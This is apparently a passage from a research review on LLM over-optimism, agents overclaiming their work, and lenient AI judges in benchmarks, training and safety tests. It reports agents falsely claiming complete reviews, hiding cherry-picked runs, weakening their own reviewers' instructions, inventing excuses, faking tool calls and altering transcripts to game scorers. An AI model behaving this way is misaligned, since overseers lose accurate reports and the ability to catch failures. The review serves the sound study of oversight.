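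Guo's team selected cases in which the evidence available at the time supported what later happened. This may have changed the proportion of gains, so the models' tendency to predict a rise might be less of a mistake among shares not selected this way. The leading models may also have remembered some outcomes, because they came out between June and August 2026, after many of the outcomes were known. Their scores dropped sharply in later periods, while those of a simple rule based on past price trends barely changed. Remembering outcomes would have made the models' forecasts more accurate and probably hidden some of their optimism.

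Missing information can also make a model too optimistic. In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to forecast the share prices of 4,978 Chinese companies six months ahead, at the end of 2024. GPT-4.1's forecasts were on average 2.4 yuan higher than DeepSeek R1's, about 12.5% of the average share price, and its errors were 12.3% larger. Its forecasts of earnings per share were also higher and less accurate.

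The gap disappeared when the researchers added summaries of Chinese news to the prompts. GPT-4.1 was relatively optimistic about companies whose bad news had appeared mainly in Chinese media, and relatively pessimistic about companies whose good news had appeared mainly there. The two models did not differ significantly on American companies or on invented companies with Chinese-sounding names. These results suggest that GPT-4.1 was optimistic about Chinese companies because it didn't know the bad news, though comparing two models can't reveal any optimism they share.

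## Do models overrate their own work?

Agents overestimate how often their work succeeds, and they often report work they didn't do. They make these errors despite having a record of the files they opened and the commands they ran, whereas a model that forecasts share prices may not have seen the relevant news.

Overclaiming is a different fault from making a mistake. An agent that opens eight of ten files, finds the only bug and reports that it read all ten has overclaimed, even though its work turned out well. An agent that reads all ten, misses the bug and reports that the code is sound has made a mistake, but its account of what it read is accurate.

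### Estimates of success

The failed OpenLibrary patch came from an experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, who gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming problems that need 107 lines of changes on average. Other copies of each model estimated the chance of success before work began, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished patch. They could read the program's files but not the test results.

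| Model | Patches that worked | Average estimate before the work | Average estimate after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Reviewers who saw the finished patch were no better at telling successes from failures than those who saw only the task. Their AUROC was slightly lower for all three models, but with 100 tasks, each of these differences could be due to chance.

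Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. One task, in the web browser qutebrowser, depended on the exact name of a setting that the agent couldn't look up. Before the work, the model noted this risk and estimated a 45% chance of success. The patch failed, but after seeing it the model had judged the logic sound and estimated an 82% chance.

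Always answering with the model's true success rate would have scored better than the reviewers' estimates. That fixed answer would have had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, while the reviewers of finished patches scored 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36. The square of the average error accounts for most of the difference (88% for GPT, 63% for Gemini and 71% for Claude), compared with about a seventh for GPT-4o in Spiro's forecasting study.

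As in peer review, lack of skill explains the low AUROC but not the high average. The models may not have known how hard these tasks were, but that doesn't explain why they assumed a high success rate rather than a low one.

The same model can also be too pessimistic partway through a task. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three-quarters, ten points below its true success rate. When Claude was shown the finished patches, its average estimate rose back to 61%. The drops during the work did little to predict failure, since Claude's estimates fell by 46 points on tasks that the agent went on to solve and by 38 points on those it failed.

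The prompts probably contributed to this swing. During the work, the model was told to consider whether the agent showed signs of confusion, while afterward it was asked how likely the patch was to be correct. An unfinished attempt also looks less convincing than a finished one, so the change can't be attributed to wording alone. When the model was asked to find bugs in the finished patch, its estimates fell but were still 20 to 40 points too high.

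### Self-preference as an explanation

In the main experiment, each model reviewed patches written by a copy of itself, so self-preference could have raised the estimates. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on a sample of 25 by having GPT-5.2 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro review each other's patches as well as their own.

| Reviewer | Average estimate for GPT's patches | Average estimate for Gemini's patches |
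|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19. GPT's ratings alone would look like strong self-preference, but the simplest reading of both results is that each reviewer judged GPT's patches to be better. GPT's patches were better over the full 100 tasks, where 35% of them worked, compared with 22% of Gemini's.

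The two effects can be separated by assuming that both reviewers see the same difference in quality, q, and that each adds s points to its own patches. GPT's gap is then q + s = 23 and Gemini's is q − s = 19, so q is 21 and s is 2. With such a small sample, the true value of s could be much larger or smaller.

Self-preference can't be the main cause of the high estimates, because the reviewers also overrated each other's patches. GPT's estimates for Gemini's patches averaged 51%, and Gemini's estimates for GPT's patches averaged 91%. The models' optimism about finished code seems to extend to other models' code, so it resembles the leniency of AI judges towards work they didn't produce.

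### Reports of work that agents didn't do

The most detailed evidence on false reports comes from OverclaimBench, a set of file-review tasks built by Smyth and colleagues. In its five scenarios, an agent must plan a software team's work from its backlog, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, audit a billing service's security, review the configuration of computing infrastructure, or decide whether a payments service is ready for release. The files fit within every model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), so agents could have read them all. The prompts were neutral and included a request to report how the agent had scoped its review.

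The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three scenarios involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their own companies' coding tools, and the four open models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code.

To decide whether an agent had read a file, the researchers identified every line that appeared only in that file. They counted the file as read if a tool, such as a search or a file viewer, showed at least one of those lines, and not just the file's name, to the agent or a subagent it had delegated work to.

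Even by this lenient rule, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the final report with the list of files read. In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the missed files.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Of these: claimed to be complete | Gap not mentioned | Gap admitted |
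|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
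| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

How honest a model looks depends on whether leaving a gap unmentioned counts as a false report. Grok made the fewest false claims of completeness but didn't mention most of its gaps. Opus 5 admitted gaps more often than any other model, but when it didn't admit one, it always claimed the review was complete. Together, the three Claude models made false claims in more of their incomplete reviews than the three GPT models did (65% versus 48%), but they also admitted the gap more often (27% versus 6%).

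The scoring rule could miss both overclaiming and underclaiming. The researchers automatically classed any run that touched every file as complete, so they did not count an agent as overclaiming if it glanced at one line of each file and claimed to have read them all in full. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines. The rule would also have missed an agent that read everything and reported only a partial review, but such underclaiming would have to be very common to balance the 622 misleading reports.

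Smyth and colleagues also deliberately made the scenarios demanding, because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus. The rates therefore describe long, tedious reviews and may be somewhat biased against Claude. For ordinary use, they cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misaligned behaviour found. Because this is a share of misaligned behaviour, it doesn't measure how often a typical session contains a false report.

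Each scenario also contained one to four planted defects, such as a security flaw whose evidence was spread over several files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that didn't mention a gap in their review missed 42.0%.

The misses came mainly from unread text, and the false claim didn't cause the extra ones. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap had the highest miss rate, 76.8%, partly because admissions were common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. Their admissions warned users, but the reports that admitted no gap still missed 45% of the planted defects.

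In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required the model to delegate work to subagents or prohibited it from doing so. Requiring delegation increased the number of complete reviews in both the Claude and GPT families. Among the reviews still incomplete, the share of misleading reports rose for Claude and stayed near 100% for GPT. The rise for Claude may partly reflect which reviews remained incomplete, since Claude completed many of the easier ones when it delegated.

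### Research agents' write-ups

Research gives agents more ways to make weak work look good, since a paper can be accurate in every sentence and still omit failed experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors to try to invent a method for training language models. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither of the tested models had seen the paper on that method.

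GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much the model's method slowed training. The longer report by Owen (2026) puts Claude Fable 5's share at 2%, so its method was practically useless. Yet both models had reported improvements after repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best results, which makes a method look better than it is.

Suppose a method has no effect, and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. On average, a single run gives the right score, but the best of five runs is about 1.2 points too high and the best of twenty about 1.9. The transcripts show that the models recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned these runs only in passing, and Sol's write-up left out its own.

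Both write-ups also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods did little or drew on existing work. Owen and Bye don't claim to know whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Two newer models, which probably knew the human method, did better but had similar faults. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which its write-up never mentioned.

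Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, traced how a false report of success can pass from one agent to the next. They built a chain of agents from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude models to take machine learning ideas from proposal to finished paper. Three of four attempts failed. The agents consistently reported success despite clear failures. The agent that evaluated the experiments relied on summaries by the agent that had run them, not the raw logs. At the writing stage, Claude Code described work as "the first ever paper" in its field regardless of the results.

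Some of this was a lack of skill. In one project, the agents kept testing a hypothesis even though their baseline (the existing method used for comparison) performed 95% below its established level, which made the comparison meaningless. In another, no agent noticed that a model's outputs were degenerate until a person stepped in. Trehan and Chopra blame preference training for the optimism but didn't test that explanation. Four attempts with 2025 models also can't show how common the problem is. The one project that succeeded produced a paper about a negative result, though people had edited it to tone down its claims.

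Wrong numbers in AI agents' papers are not always signs of boasting. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined 135 papers that nine agents had written on 15 research problems. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 21 as honest accounts of the work. The researchers then checked a sample of numbers by hand and found 53 that the agents' files didn't support. Of these, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to something else, such as a different experiment or the baseline. The other six had no source in the files.

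Several of the errors made the work look better than it was. One paper reported 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, and another reported the baseline's result as the new method's. But careless copying can also make results look worse, and the study has no count of how many errors went each way. It therefore shows that agents' papers are unreliable but doesn't establish that they are too favourable.

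The same study offers another check on self-preference. The official judge was an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's two agents scored highest. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, regraded 30 of the papers and also put OpenAI's agents first. A simple program that matched numbers to files without a language model did too, tracing 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but no more than 17% for any other agent. The ranking does not seem to come from a judge favouring its own family, though Opus passed twice as many of the 30 papers as the official judge did.

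Sol was among the best agents at reporting traceable numbers, but it admitted only 5% of its incomplete file reviews and concealed its repeated runs in Epoch AI's test. These results suggest that a model can copy figures correctly and still omit facts that would make its work look worse.

Agents can also write too obscurely. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), human researchers reviewed two papers by agents on questions the researchers had recently studied themselves, and rejected both. One reviewer said the prose was so "dense and heavily hedged" that it hid what the agent had found. The other objected that an agent had overstated a negative result by concluding, after a few signals failed, that no useful signal existed.

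*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) lists overconfidence in weak hypotheses among the recurring failures of a GPT-5 agent that beat the existing methods in one of 15 attempts. An overconfident agent may waste time by continuing to pursue an idea despite evidence against it, even if its final report is honest.

### What developers report

AI companies now test their own models for false reports and publish the results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests called "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool" in a section on not deceiving users.

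Newer models haven't improved in every respect. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

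Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models give scores for "false completion claims", according to Smyth and colleagues. In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic also acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without checking them. Each company chooses its own tasks and its own definition of a false report, so these scores can show whether one company's models are improving but are a poor guide to which company's models are more honest. OverclaimBench is better for that comparison because it used the same files and the same rule for every model.

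### Which account fits

An inability to see errors is a better explanation for the estimates of success than for the false reports. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study could barely tell good patches from bad, even when they had the code. But to report accurately which files it has read, an agent only needs to check a record it already has.

Agents can lose track of that record in a long session, and Trehan and Chopra's agents often forgot what they had already done. An agent that delegates may also have no record of what its subagents skipped. But forgetting is a weaker explanation when an agent claims a complete review after reading almost nothing than when it overlooks one file among dozens. Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. In Epoch AI's test, the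 models wrote in their transcripts that the repeated runs would inflate their scores.

How a question is phrased affects both estimates and reports. Claude's estimates went from too low to too high on the same tasks when the phrasing changed, and OpenAI's instructions reduced omissions. Phrasing is a weaker explanation for the false claims in OverclaimBench, where the prompts asked agents to describe the scope of their review and didn't suggest an answer.

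The explanation that best fits the false reports is that models are rewarded for apparent success. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI attributed false claims by o3, its 2025 reasoning model, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. They also cite an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents tried to game a security test. Some agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and experimented with altering those transcripts. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

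Smyth and colleagues point out that training could also produce false reports without ever rewarding one. If the training tasks were easy enough that models always did the work they reported, training would have rewarded "do the work" and "report that the work is done" equally. A model that had learned only to report completion would look honest until it was given a task long enough to make the work demanding.

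OpenAI's remedy for o3 was to train it on impossible tasks and reward it for admitting failure. Yet 94% of the later GPT-5.6 models' incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. One possible reason is that training a model to admit it can't do a task may not teach it to admit it skipped part of a task it could do. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on each kind of task and comparing their reports on the same files.

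## What favourable judging does to AI-assisted oversight

Developers use AI judges to check the work of other models because people can't read it all. These judges score agents on benchmarks, supply rewards during training, review finished work and grade safety-test transcripts. In each role, a lenient judge makes people think a system works better than it does, and a lenient judge used in training can also make the system worse.

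### Accepting unfinished tasks

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of agents that operate a computer by clicking, typing and running commands. The agents attempted tasks on websites, Windows, Linux and Android. Three people labelled each run, and senior reviewers settled their disagreements, which arose in about a quarter of runs. The final set had 440 successes and 579 failures. Each judge read the agent's log of its reasoning and actions, looked at the last five screenshots and gave a verdict.

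The table gives the error rates of six judges, in per cent. The hard set contains 284 of the runs, mostly ones the human labellers had disagreed on.

| Judge | Failures passed, all runs | Successes rejected, all runs | Failures passed, hard set | Successes rejected, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12 | 8 | 32 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 3 | 55 | 9 |
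| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 27 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 3 | 83 | 9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 54 | 0.2 | 99 | 1 |

Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one across the judges, and by about two to one among the strongest. The mix of successful and failed runs explains little of this imbalance, because a judge that erred at the same rate on both would make only about 1.3 wrong acceptances for each wrong rejection.

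Two-thirds of all errors were acceptances of an incomplete task. Sun and colleagues report that this was every judge's most common error, making up at least 48% of each one's mistakes. That minimum can't be right for GPT-5.2, whose error rates imply about 45 wrong acceptances and 119 wrong rejections. Wrong acceptances of every kind were only about 28% of its mistakes, so leniency, though common among these judges, is not universal.

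The judges seem to rely heavily on what the agent wrote. Removing the log of the agent's reasoning and actions changed 23% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7 points on average. Changing which screenshots the judges saw altered only 5–7% of verdicts, about as many as rerunning the same judge with more randomness. Sun and colleagues conclude that a confident closing claim can fool a judge that relies on the agent's account. This is plausible, but the log also contains useful evidence, and most of its value came from the list of actions, not the stated reasoning. A more direct test would change only the closing claim.

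### Inflated benchmark scores

When a benchmark uses a lenient judge, its readers overestimate how often agents succeed. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) rescored two agents on three web benchmarks with a stricter AI judge they built. One agent used GPT-5, and the other was Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model. The table shows their success rates, in per cent.

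| Benchmark | GPT-5, benchmark's judge | GPT-5, stricter judge | Fara-7B, benchmark's judge | Fara-7B, stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 90.6 | 71.0 | 74.6 | 37.9 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 62.0 | 48.6 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| WebTailBench | 62.5 | 39.9 | 39.6 | 23.2 |

GPT-5 came out ahead every time, so someone choosing between the two agents would have made the same choice with either judge. This is a good reason not to dismiss benchmarks with lenient judges. If a judge adds the same number of points to every score, the ranking doesn't change.

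The size of the lead is less reliable. On WebVoyager, GPT-5 led by 16 points with the benchmark's judge and by 33 with the stricter one. Lenient judging usually narrows a lead because the weaker agent has more failures that the judge can pass by mistake. But on WebTailBench, the benchmark's judge widened the lead from 17 to 23 points. It passed 49% of the GPT-5 runs that the stricter judge failed, but only 25% of Fara-7B's.

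A difference like that could reverse a close ranking. Suppose one agent succeeds on 45% of tasks and another on 40%, and the judge passes every success. If it also passes 25% of the better agent's failures and 49% of the other's, it will report success rates of 59% and 69%, making the better agent appear ten points worse.

When checked against human labels on Fara-7B's runs, the stricter judge passed 1% to 8% of failures but rejected nearly a third of successes. The true success rates are therefore probably higher than its figures. Some of the GPT-5 runs it failed had probably succeeded, which would help explain why the benchmark's judge passed so many of them.

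### What a lenient reward teaches

In a common training method, a model attempts the same task several times and a judge scores each attempt. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. If the judge adds the same amount to every score, the model learns the same thing, because the average rises by that amount too.

Errors in pass/fail verdicts weaken the lesson without necessarily changing it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on this kind of training, gives the strength of the training signal as

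share of good work passed − share of bad work passed

which is 1 for a perfect judge. For the judge in the earlier example, which passes 90% of good work and half of the bad, it is 0.4. The model still learns to do good work, but more slowly. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) supports this with a mathematical model and controlled experiments. Errors mainly slowed learning while the difference was above zero, but bad answers took over when it fell below zero.

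Software tests that pass some faulty programs seem fairly safe as rewards by this standard. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), training with such tests didn't make wrong programs more common in any of three model families. But the average doesn't show that close to half of the reward the tests gave wrongly went to programs with real bugs.

The formula assumes that a judge's errors depend only on whether the work is good. If they also depend on how the agent describes its work, training can go in the wrong direction. Suppose an agent succeeds 40% of the time when it works through a long task to the end. It could instead stop early and either report success or admit that the task is unfinished. The table shows how often two invented judges pass each kind of run.

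| Run | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Full attempt that succeeds | 90% | 90% |
| Full attempt that fails | 20% | 10% |
| Stops early and reports success | 60% | 10% |
| Stops early and admits it | 5% | 5% |

With the lenient judge, a full attempt earns an average reward of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. Stopping early and reporting success earns 0.60, so training favours it, even though the judge passes real successes more often than any kind of failure. With the strict judge, a full attempt earns 0.42 and the false report only 0.10. Under both judges, an agent that has stopped early earns more by hiding it, but the gain is much larger with the lenient judge.

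This training also makes the judge less accurate. Suppose that before training, 30% of the runs that stop early report success. The lenient judge passes 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 5%, or about 22%, of them. If training raises the share reporting success to 90%, the same judge passes about 55%. Developers who measured the judge's error rate only before training would greatly underestimate it afterwards. They would also see rewards rise and could mistake this for progress.

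Sun and colleagues warn that rewarding agents for failures misjudged as successes reinforces incorrect behaviour. They didn't compare agents trained with lenient judges to agents trained with strict ones, so the size of the effect is unknown. Agents have falsely reported complete reviews, as would be expected from this feedback loop, but those reports could have other causes.

Cost makes lenient rewards more likely. Sun and colleagues calculate that a modest training run needs 51,200 verdicts. Using GPT-5.5 as the judge would cost roughly $2,300 per run, and using Claude Opus 4.8 would cost roughly $4,000. A large project needs many such runs. The cheaper judges were mostly more lenient. On the hard set, no judge costing less than $3 for the whole benchmark got more than 57% of verdicts right, except those the researchers had trained themselves.

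### Reviewers who believe the write-up

Ryan Greenblatt's essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) is the fullest account of how leniency affects everyday reviewing. Its argument is based on personal experience rather than measurement, and mostly concerns Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt often had these models work unsupervised for long periods on very hard tasks that were difficult to check, and acknowledges that this probably made the problems more common than in ordinary use.

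Greenblatt found that a separate copy of the model, reviewing the work with instructions to be critical and not to trust existing descriptions, gave a reasonable picture of simple work. On harder work, the reviewer sometimes came away from the write-up believing that the agent had achieved something it hadn't. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer had instructions to look for the exact kind of cheating that had taken place. Reviewers without such instructions missed cheating much more often.

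Agents that started their own reviewers also sometimes wrote instructions that made the reviews much less critical. Greenblatt tentatively attributes this to a general habit of playing down problems. If a reviewer found unfinished work, the agent sometimes made up an excuse, such as a time limit that didn't exist, and AI reviewers often accepted these excuses.

The reviewers' ratings were a poor guide to progress because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. In one case, several agents worked separately on improving a numerical score, and one got a much better result by cheating. Greenblatt asked another model to describe the approaches and merge them. Its description didn't clearly point out the cheating, so Greenblatt spent time refining a combination that included it. When asked directly, the model immediately identified one approach as cheating.

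Choosing work by its reviews may make this worse, even without further training. Greenblatt noticed that when a system of agents used regular reviews to decide what to do next, even a separate reviewer seemed to judge the project less accurately afterwards, though this is only one user's impression. The system may have kept whatever impressed its own reviewers, which would tend to impress similar reviewers too. This resembles the feedback loop in training.

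Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training. The essay describes the result as a collection of habits and motivated reasoning, not a deliberate plan to deceive.

Greenblatt also gave about a 70% chance that within a year (by April 2027) the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to usefulness, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost eliminated. These forecasts account for models being given harder tasks as they improve. But Greenblatt thought similar problems would very likely persist where experts often disagree and no program can check the answer.

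A reader of an essay on Redwood Research's blog asked how to tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it. According to the essay, many of its examples could be either. Models readily admit problems when asked, which suggests that they often had the necessary information. But a direct question also prompts a fresh check, so the admission doesn't prove that the model had already noticed the problem.

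An employee of an AI company praised the essay but objected that it left out how much better things had gone than many people feared. The employee said that current models don't scheme against their developers and will generally admit mistakes when asked. That is reassuring about models' intentions, but it helps only users who know what to ask. Another respondent compared the behaviour to employees exaggerating their achievements to win promotion, and suggested that it may be easier to correct in models than in an organisation of people.

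*models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a LessWrong essay, challenges a stronger claim, that models always pursue whatever would earn a reward in training. Such a model would waste huge amounts of time on tricks that don't work outside training, and the essay argues that everyday users don't see this. A commenter disagreed, citing Greenblatt's experience. The essay is partly compatible with Greenblatt's, which describes a mixture of learned habits rather than a single aim. The people involved also use models for different tasks, so each could be describing their experience accurately.

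### Safety tests

Lenient judging could also lead people to believe a model is safer than it is. Developers and outside researchers use models to grade safety tests, as Smyth and colleagues did in OverclaimBench. If the judge misses half of the bad behaviour, the reported rate of bad behaviour will be half the true rate.

Favourable judging could also hide an increase in misbehaviour from one model to the next. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of test runs and the judge catches half of the cases, so the reported rate is 2.5%. Its successor misbehaves in 6% of runs but describes its actions more convincingly, and the judge catches only 40% of the cases. The reported rate falls to 2.4%, so the successor looks slightly safer.

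Summaries of test results could add to the error by dropping caveats, as summaries of medical research often do, but none of the studies above measured this for safety tests. Greenblatt found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much less well behaved than a plain reading of Anthropic's system cards would suggest, but doesn't blame AI summaries. The essay attributes the gap to unusual tasks, Anthropic's tuning of its models to its own tests, and possibly commercial incentives to understate problems.

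### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Adding another reviewer helps only if it catches problems that the others miss. Suppose 65 of 100 pieces of work are flawed, and a reviewer passes half of the flawed ones, or about 32. A second reviewer that is equally lenient but makes independent mistakes will catch half of those, leaving about 16. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, all 32 will remain.

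Real reviewers fall somewhere between these extremes. If two reviewers each pass a share *p* of flawed work, and their mistakes have a correlation of *r*, the share that gets past both is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for nine models from seven companies. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so by a standard formula the nine votes were worth

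9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes.

With a correlation of 0.39 between judges' errors, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. Using models from different companies helped little, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

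Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as panels of AI judges. That comparison favours people, because the correct answer was defined as the one most people gave, so most people could never be wrong about the same sentence.

Asking the same model repeatedly adds even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts from Qwen3 models, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. For the smallest Qwen3 model, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

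The table applies some of these correlations to the 65 flawed pieces. It is only an illustration, because the correlations come from other tasks and include errors in both directions.

| Second reviewer | Correlation | Flawed pieces that pass both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 16 |
| Different model, at Kohli's average | 0.39 | 23 |
| Same MiniMax model again | 0.70 | 28 |
| Same Qwen3 model again | 0.95 | 32 |

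In Sun's study, a majority vote among the best three judges of computer tasks was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone. At least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of runs, but that is expected when a pool includes both very lenient and very strict judges, since one of them will nearly always be correct. A better way of combining verdicts would still have to identify which judge to believe on a given run, which is difficult.

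These studies gave every judge the same material. In the situation that Greenblatt describes, the reviewers also read a write-up by an agent with a reason to look successful, which could make their mistakes more alike. Two reviewers who read only the code and the logs might agree less often, but their agreement would be stronger evidence that they were right.

### Reasons for less alarm

A program can sometimes check what an agent did without relying on the agent's own account. *OpenComputer* (2026) tested two ways of checking 120 computer tasks by comparing their results with human verdicts. Programs that read the application's final state agreed with people on 113 tasks, while an AI judge agreed on 95. The programs could read the exact contents of a file or setting, but the judge had to infer them from screenshots and fragments of text.

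An AI judge can make similar checks if it has access to the machine. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes an agent that recorded three video clips when the user had asked for one and then claimed to have finished. Two ordinary judges accepted the claim, but a judge that inspected the stored files rejected it. In another case, both ordinary judges made the opposite error, marking a successful run as a failure, and only the application's database showed that they were wrong.

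Such checks cover only some of the tasks people give agents. Someone has to write a program for each kind of task, and programs cannot inspect a machine that no longer exists. Programs also cannot easily judge whether a research plan is sensible or an argument is persuasive. Greenblatt found the behaviour most common on tasks like these.

Human review can also be lenient, which makes lenient AI review look less alarming by comparison. Rosset and colleagues had people judge 106 of Fara-7B's runs, then showed them the stricter AI judge's verdict and reasoning. The people changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure, after the judge pointed out a fault they had missed. Some may have deferred to it. The researchers also re-examined 30 runs from an older collection that human experts had labelled successful, and considered eight of them failures.

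People and AI judges may be lenient about the same runs. The best judge's accuracy fell from 90% on all runs to 70% on Sun's hard set, which consists mostly of runs the human labellers had disagreed about. Part of the drop is explained by how the researchers chose the set, because they favoured failures that looked like successes. Even so, a person who reads the same log and screenshots as an AI judge is probably not a fully independent second reviewer.

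## How far the bias can be corrected

Human reviewers miss many of the same faults as AI judges, so it would help to correct the judges themselves. Many remedies that look successful only lower every score. Lowering every score is enough for Judge A in the earlier example, whose marks were all two points too high. Judges B and C gave every essay the same mark, so they need a remedy that separates good work from bad.

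### Asking for faults

In the study of coding agents by Kaddour and colleagues, a bug-finding prompt instructed reviewers to look for edge cases and gaps in a patch before estimating its chance of working. Reviewers gave at least a 70% chance of working to 72% of failing patches with the ordinary prompt and to 45% with the bug-finding prompt.

Lowering every estimate by the same amount would also produce this improvement, so it doesn't show that the reviewers got better at recognising failures. The table shows how far the prompt lowered estimates for patches that worked and for patches that failed.

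| Model | Fall for working patches | Fall for failing patches | AUROC, ordinary prompt | AUROC, bug-finding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The prompt lowered GPT's estimates almost equally for both groups, so GPT became less optimistic but no better at telling them apart. Platt scaling improved its calibration more. This simple statistical adjustment uses known outcomes to fit a curve that converts raw estimates into more realistic probabilities. It cut GPT's calibration error (the average gap between stated probabilities and actual success rates) to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. The paper doesn't mention testing the curve on separate tasks, so the error on new tasks would probably be higher. Because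 GPT's raw estimates barely distinguished good patches from bad, the adjusted ones must mostly be close to 35%, its overall success rate. They would be right on average but of little use for deciding which patches to accept.

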